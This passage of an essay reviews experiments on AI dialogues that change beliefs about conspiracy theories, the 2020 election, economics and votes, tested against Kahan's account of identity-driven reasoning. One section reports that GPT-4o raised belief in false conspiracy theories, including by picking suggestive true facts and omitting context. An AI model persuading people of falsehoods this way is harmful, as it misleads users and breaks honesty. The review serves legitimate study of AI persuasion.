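Kahan could accept nearly all of this. He does not appear to have commented on the AI experiments, so his likely objection has to be inferred from his published criteria. By those criteria, many conspiracy beliefs are not signs of group loyalty. The most common topic in the 2024 experiments, at 15% of conversations, was the assassination of John F. Kennedy. Ballot and colleagues mention this because the event has little personal relevance for most people today. It also has little bearing on group loyalty, since few people would lose a friend by deciding that Lee Harvey Oswald acted alone. None of these dialogues used Kahan's test, which varies only what the evidence means for the group.

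*Just the Facts* includes some data relevant to the objection. In the first study, belief fell by 8 points among people who called their theory very or extremely important to their view of the world. In the second, the effect was 9.8 points for beliefs that important and 14.7 points for less important ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers also asked whether friends and family had said they agreed with the theory. Among the quarter of participants who reported the most agreement, the dialogue reduced belief by 7.3 points more than the control conversation did, compared with about 13 points in the full sample. The relationship between this agreement and the size of the effect was again not statistically significant.

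Costello and colleagues take these results as evidence against a strong version of motivated reasoning, in which believers don't respond to counterevidence. They are right about that version, but both differences are in the direction Kahan would expect, and the study was too small to rule out fairly large differences. The question about friends is also an imperfect measure of what he has in mind, because a family can share the suspicion that the CIA killed Kennedy without minding if one of them drops it.

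The experiments on the Trump and Kirk shootings covered more partisan events and found no reliable difference between Republicans and Democrats in how far the dialogue moved them. This result is less informative than it seems because participants chose their own theories. After the attempt on Trump's life, one popular story held that the shooting was staged and another that Democratic operatives had planned it. Supporters of the two parties may have been giving up quite different beliefs, not all of which suited their side. The theories were also only days old, so they had had little time to become tests of loyalty. Dialogues about antisemitic theories and about fraud in the 2020 election, which Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) tested on Republicans in *Dialogues on Democracy*, come closer to the beliefs that Kahan has in mind.

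A participant who changes her rating on a private form also faces no social consequences. The two-month follow-up partly addresses this, since by then people had spent weeks among friends who might have persuaded them to return to their old beliefs. But the second and third ratings were as private as the first.

Average falls in belief also don't show how many people were unconvinced. In *Just the Facts*, 474 of the 1,058 people who received factual arguments and explained their reaction afterwards had not lowered their rating. Brown, Wardle and Scales studied such resistance by rereading the transcripts of the 2024 experiments. Describing that work, Wardle and colleagues stress how central resistance was among the people most invested in a theory. One unconvinced participant wrote, "I'm sick of talking to a pile of wires and electrical impulses." Others found the AI naive or too trusting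 of official sources, and some said that liberals had programmed it. Wardle and colleagues worry that the conversations may have strengthened some people's beliefs, but do not show that this happened.

This is compatible with the finding in *Just the Facts* that belief fell on average even among the most confident fifth of participants, since some of them could have changed their beliefs a lot while others did not change theirs at all. It is unclear from the transcripts why people resisted. Someone who complains that liberals built the AI may be defending her side, or she may honestly expect an AI built by liberals to be unreliable on the subject.

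### Arguing for a conspiracy theory

People who respond to evidence may also respond to something that only looks like evidence. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and had an AI argue for or against it. In the first of their four experiments, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against. The standard version of GPT-4o was about as persuasive in both directions. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false, yet participants rated the arguments in favour as stronger than the arguments against.

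So people who are willing to follow arguments do not necessarily end up nearer the truth. This result does not support Kahan's account, because these participants had no firm belief to protect and their politics did not predict how far they moved. It counts more against Pennycook and Rand's expectation that reasoning makes people more accurate, since someone who reasons carefully from invented facts will still go wrong. Bayesian updating does not prevent this either, because a person who has good grounds to trust a report, and gives it the weight it would deserve if it were genuine, has updated properly even if the report is fabricated.

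In the third experiment, the researchers told the AI to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It then raised belief by just 4.6 points when arguing for a theory, but still lowered it by 11.0 points when arguing against. The increase was smaller than the standard model's partly because in 15% of conversations the AI did not argue for the theory as instructed, and often argued against it. When it did argue for the theory, its effect was about 64% as large as the standard model's. It did this by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out their context, which means that even true statements can lead a responsive listener to a false conclusion.

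Arguing for the truth did have some advantages. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. The effect of the AI's false claims was also easy to reverse. When a second conversation corrected them, belief dropped by 19 points, to below its starting level.

The fourth experiment, which used newer models, also asked people to draft a social media post about the theory and say how likely they were to share it. Arguments against the theory cut the proportion who would post in its favour by 24 percentage points. Arguments for it raised that proportion by at most 9 points, whichever model was used. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are careful about what they share because spreading falsehoods can damage their reputation. In Kahan's account people are also concerned about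 their standing, but here that concern favoured accuracy. Whether it does so elsewhere presumably depends on what a person's friends believe.

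## Do AI dialogues still change minds when the belief or the AI is linked to a group?

AI dialogues work less well on partisan beliefs, such as the claim that fraud decided the 2020 election, than on older conspiracy theories. That is what we would expect if group loyalty makes people discount evidence, but the difference may have another cause.

### Election fraud and antisemitism

Before the 2024 election, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues ran the two experiments reported in *Dialogues on Democracy*, with 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud. Participants rated how likely it was that fraud had changed the 2020 result, and how confident they were in a summary of their own claim, both from 0 to 100. Some then talked to an AI that answered their claim with facts. For others, the AI also fitted its arguments to values they had described earlier. The comparison groups either heard from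 an AI that called their claim false without giving evidence or argued with one about whether cats or dogs make better companions. The supplement to *Dialogues on Democracy* gives these differences, in points:

| Comparison | Fraud changed the result | Confidence in own claim |
|---|---|---|
| Facts against bare denial (first experiment) | −3.7 | −4.1 |
| Values against bare denial (first experiment) | −2.4 | −2.2 |
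| Facts against pets (second experiment) | −3.6 | −4.4 |
| Bare denial against pets (second experiment) | −2.3 | +0.2 |

Only the differences for the factual dialogue are statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The values dialogue did not differ significantly from the factual one. In the first experiment, 15% of people dropped out of the factual dialogue and 7% dropped out of the bare-denial dialogue, but counting dropouts as unmoved barely changes the results.

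Hopkins and colleagues also say that the strongest deniers moved most, but this does not hold up when those deniers are compared with equally strong deniers in the control groups. That comparison is fairer because extreme ratings tend to soften anyway when people answer again. According to the supplementary analyses, the dialogues' effect did not depend on how strongly people had believed. In the first experiment, the factual dialogue cut people's confidence in their own claim by 6.2 points among those the researchers call die-hards and by 2.8 among everyone else. In the second, it cut confidence by 2.9 points among die-hards and 5.2 among the rest.

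The effects are small. In the second experiment, people ended about 87% confident of their claim after talking about pets and about 83% after the factual dialogue. Those are odds of roughly 7:1 and 5:1, so on average people treated the AI's whole case as evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 5:7, much weaker than the 1:2 in *Just the Facts*. Kahan would expect this gap. But these Republicans had also spent four years hearing about fraud from politicians they trusted, which could weaken the effect of a short chat with an AI even if group loyalty played no part.

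Goel and colleagues found more selective resistance. In *Artificial Influence?*, they had 1,690 Americans discuss a false or unsupported belief with ChatGPT, and 29% switched to the accurate alternative. Goel (2025), in *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, reports that certainty fell for every such belief associated with Democrats and for most of those associated with Republicans. The exceptions were beliefs about the causes of climate change and the safety of COVID-19 vaccines. This fits Kahan's account, since climate change is his standard example of a fact that has become a badge of group membership. However, Goel gives no figures for the two exceptions, and certainty also fell for election fraud, which is at least as partisan.

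Belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories was much easier to reduce. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues recruited 1,224 Americans who endorsed at least one of six such theories, for example that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events. Some discussed their theory with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, some talked to it about working from home, and some only read that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory. The debunking dialogue lowered belief by 13.1 points more than the unrelated conversation (0.64 standard deviations) and by 9.3 points more than the statement alone.

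About five weeks later, 896 participants returned. Average belief among those who had argued with the AI was 82 before the dialogue, 67 just after it and 70 at the follow-up. Belief in the control group had also fallen by then, so the researchers estimate that 49% of the original effect was still evident.

These theories have long ties to religious and ethnic prejudice, but they are not obviously badges of membership in Kahan's sense. Participants' political party made no significant difference to how much their beliefs changed, and in many social circles a person would gain standing by giving up such a belief. The dialogue worked somewhat less well on the quarter of participants who believed most in the six theories overall, and on those who liked Jews least. Prejudice could explain this, but so could the fact that someone who accepts several related theories has more reasons to doubt a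 rebuttal of one of them. Rand, in *Debunking Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories Using Human-AI Dialogues*, concludes that identity and prejudice "do not totally blind you". The data support this modest claim, which is compatible with Kahan's view.

### An AI on the other side

American politicians have begun to argue about whose side chatbots are on, and Trump has called AI "woke". DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested what such accusations do to persuasion. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject:

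- The federal government should balance its budget as a household does.
- Rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing.
- Every job an immigrant takes is one less for a citizen.
- Trade deficits are bad because they shrink factories and send jobs abroad.
- Tax cuts pay for themselves.
- Buying American makes the country wealthier.

Each participant had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT about one of their beliefs. The researchers told the model to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could without making up evidence. The researchers varied the text that participants read beforehand.

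| Text before the conversation | Average fall in belief (0–4 scale) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.20 |
| AI systems may be biased, in no particular direction | No detectable difference from none |
| ChatGPT's training data favour the other party | 0.93 |
| The same, plus its chief executive's links to the other party | 0.86 |

The strongest warning was factually accurate. Republicans read that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had once compared Trump to Hitler and had donated to help re-elect Joe Biden, and saw him pictured with the Democrat Nancy Pelosi. Democrats read about Altman's million-dollar donation to Trump's inaugural fund and saw him pictured with Trump. This warning reduced persuasion by 28%, with a plausible range from 16% to 40%. It also cut the share of people who completely reversed their view from 34% to 22%.

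The loss was not significantly larger among strong partisans, among people who most disliked the other party, or for misconceptions that suited the participant's own party. But these comparisons are weak. Judging by the margins of error, the warning's effect would have had to differ between the two halves of the sample by roughly the size of the average effect for the difference to be significant.

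DiGiuseppe and Robison then had another AI model compare pairs of transcripts. People who had read the strongest warning wrote more and argued more, but were no more dismissive. The researchers had expected people who merely discounted a biased source to make less effort, and people defending their party to produce counterarguments. They therefore take the longer, more combative replies as a sign of motivated reasoning.

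That inference is too quick, because source discounting predicts short replies only if people discount a source by paying it less attention. A juror who learns that a witness has a stake in the verdict may listen more closely and want to ask more questions. People had also been warned to be aware, as they talked, that the AI might reflect the other side's views. A careful person would respond to that warning by arguing back, whether or not she had a party to defend.

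Source discounting can also produce a loss of this size. Suppose a believer who is 80% sure of a claim would drop to 60% without a warning. If the warning removes 28% of that drop, she ends at about 66%. Under the assumptions of the earlier example of a doubtful source, this requires only that her confidence in the AI's soundness fall from about 76% to 59%, which is a reasonable response to learning that someone has skewed its training data.

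This explanation has trouble with misconceptions that did not suit the participant's party. A Democrat might believe, for example, that tax cuts pay for themselves. She reads that ChatGPT leans right, and ChatGPT then tells her that they don't. From a right-leaning source this is a concession, so a careful reasoner should give it more weight. Kahan's account doesn't predict resistance here either, since she loses no standing among Democrats by abandoning a Republican idea. Yet the warning's effect persisted when the researchers took into account whether the misconception suited the participant's party. If that result is reliable, people were probably discounting whatever they were told by an AI they linked to the other party, which is cruder than the reasoning either account describes.

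DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment differed from Kahan's test because it varied the source's allegiance. That gives people a reason to doubt the evidence but leaves the social consequences of changing their minds the same. A version closer to Kahan's would describe ChatGPT the same way to everyone, and tell some participants that most people in their party had given up the belief and others that only people in the other party had.

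### Does hostility alone reduce persuasion?

If people discount an AI simply because it belongs to an opponent, a label alone should make them do so. Pennycook (2025) reported in a September talk at Ohio State University, *Dialogues with AI Demonstrate the Persuasive Power of Facts and Evidence*, that AI changes beliefs substantially even when researchers explicitly label it as partisan. The published abstract gives no figures. It also mentions warning people of the AI's aim and asking them to win the argument. Costello and colleagues tested similar variations in *Just the Facts*, but no paper with the partisan label appears to have followed. The results of the talk and the warning experiment may be consistent, since 72% of the persuasion remained under the strongest warning. A 28% loss would also have been easy to miss in an experiment the size of the first study in *Just the Facts*.

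An AI labeled Chinese persuaded Americans as much as one labeled American in an experiment by Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), reported in *The persuasive power of large language models*. They told 403 Americans that they were debating either "DiscoveryAI", an American model, or "ZhengheAI", a Chinese one, but both were GPT-4o. The topic was either government surveillance or whether social media makes people stupid. Participants thought the Chinese model was less benevolent and honest than the American one, but equally competent. Across the whole experiment, their views shifted by an average of about 10 points out of 100.

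This suggests that a label weakens persuasion only when it gives people a reason to expect slanted evidence, and that a Chinese name doesn't give them one when the subject is social media. But the study could rule out only label effects of about half the size of the persuasive effect or larger, so it could have missed a loss of persuasion like the one DiGiuseppe and Robison found.

Open opposition doesn't seem to harden people's views either. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026), 469 Americans argued with an AI about issues such as postal voting and oil drilling, and 58 wrote essays instead. The gap between how people felt about their own side and the other side narrowed by similar amounts after an adversarial debate (0.34 standard deviations) and a cooperative discussion (0.27). The researchers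 had expected people defending their own view to become more hostile to the other side in a debate than in a discussion. People who defended their view against the AI also moved further towards the other side on the issue than people who defended it in an essay.

These gains depended on the format. When participants had to argue against their own view, the AI did no better than an essay at improving feelings, and it had no clear advantage with all formats combined. The essay group was very small. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, the factual dialogue did not significantly change how much warmer Republicans felt towards their own party than towards the other.

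### Policies and votes

Policy opinions depend on what people want as well as on facts. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The most advanced models shifted opinion by 8.6 to 11.8 points out of 100, compared with a control group. A month after the first study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

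The most effective instruction, to supply facts and evidence, produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which recasts an argument to suit the listener's values, did worse than the instruction simply to be persuasive. Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point on average. If people judged a position mainly by whether it suited their group, arguments fitted to their values and politics should have had a larger advantage. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that messages tailored to the individual were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

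The methods that made the AI more persuasive also made its claims less accurate, so the amount of apparent evidence seems to have swayed participants more than its quality did. However, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared seven models and found that explicit sources and numbers were not associated with larger shifts, whereas calls to action were. This is a correlation across conversations, so it is weaker evidence than Hackenburg's randomised instructions.

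Voting for a president is probably a more important sign of group membership than most policy opinions. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), an AI argued for one of the two leading candidates in three elections. The table compares people who heard the case for a candidate with people who heard the case for the rival.

| Election | Candidate | Extra share who would vote for the candidate (percentage points) |
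|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | Kamala Harris | 3.1 |
| | Donald Trump | 2.2 |
| Canada, 2025 | Mark Carney | 8.4 |
| | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 |
| Poland, 2025, first round | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 |
| | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 |

In the American experiment, the AI increased the share who would vote for its candidate by 2.1 points for Harris and 1.4 for Trump, compared with the same people's answers beforehand. Neither increase differed significantly between the candidate's supporters and opponents, but Lin and colleagues think opponents changed mostly because they warmed to the candidate, and supporters mostly because they became more likely to vote. Likelihood of voting rose by 2.6 points among Trump supporters and 2.4 among Harris supporters when the AI argued for their own candidate, and did not measurably change in either group when it argued for the rival.

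Telling the AI to avoid facts reduced its effect on votes for Poilievre from 7.2 points to 2.5. It did not significantly change the AI's effect on votes for Carney or for either Polish candidate, so the evidence that AI persuades people through facts is less consistent here than for conspiracy theories.

AI dialogues shifted votes in the United States by one or two points, compared with more than ten for belief in classic conspiracy theories. The pattern is less clear in Canada, where the share of people who would vote for the AI's candidate rose by 5.0 points for Carney and 7.2 for Poilievre. By comparison, Republicans' belief that fraud changed the 2020 US result fell by less than 4 points. This comparison is rough because the Canadian figures count voters and the Republican figure averages confidence, but it does not suggest that votes are always harder to change than factual beliefs.

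Kahan could explain the small American effects by saying that voting for Trump and believing the election was stolen both show which side someone is on. Pennycook and Rand could reply that Americans had already heard nearly everything about Trump, so the AI had little new evidence to offer. They could add that a voter can accept a new fact and still have good reason to keep supporting her candidate, as with the fact-checks of Trump.

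To separate these explanations, researchers would need to test an issue that divides the parties but whose arguments few people have heard, or an issue whose arguments are familiar to everybody but that doesn't divide the parties. Lin and colleagues also found large effects on support for a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics, but the measure was probably unfamiliar to most voters and only loosely tied to party, so large effects would be expected under either explanation.
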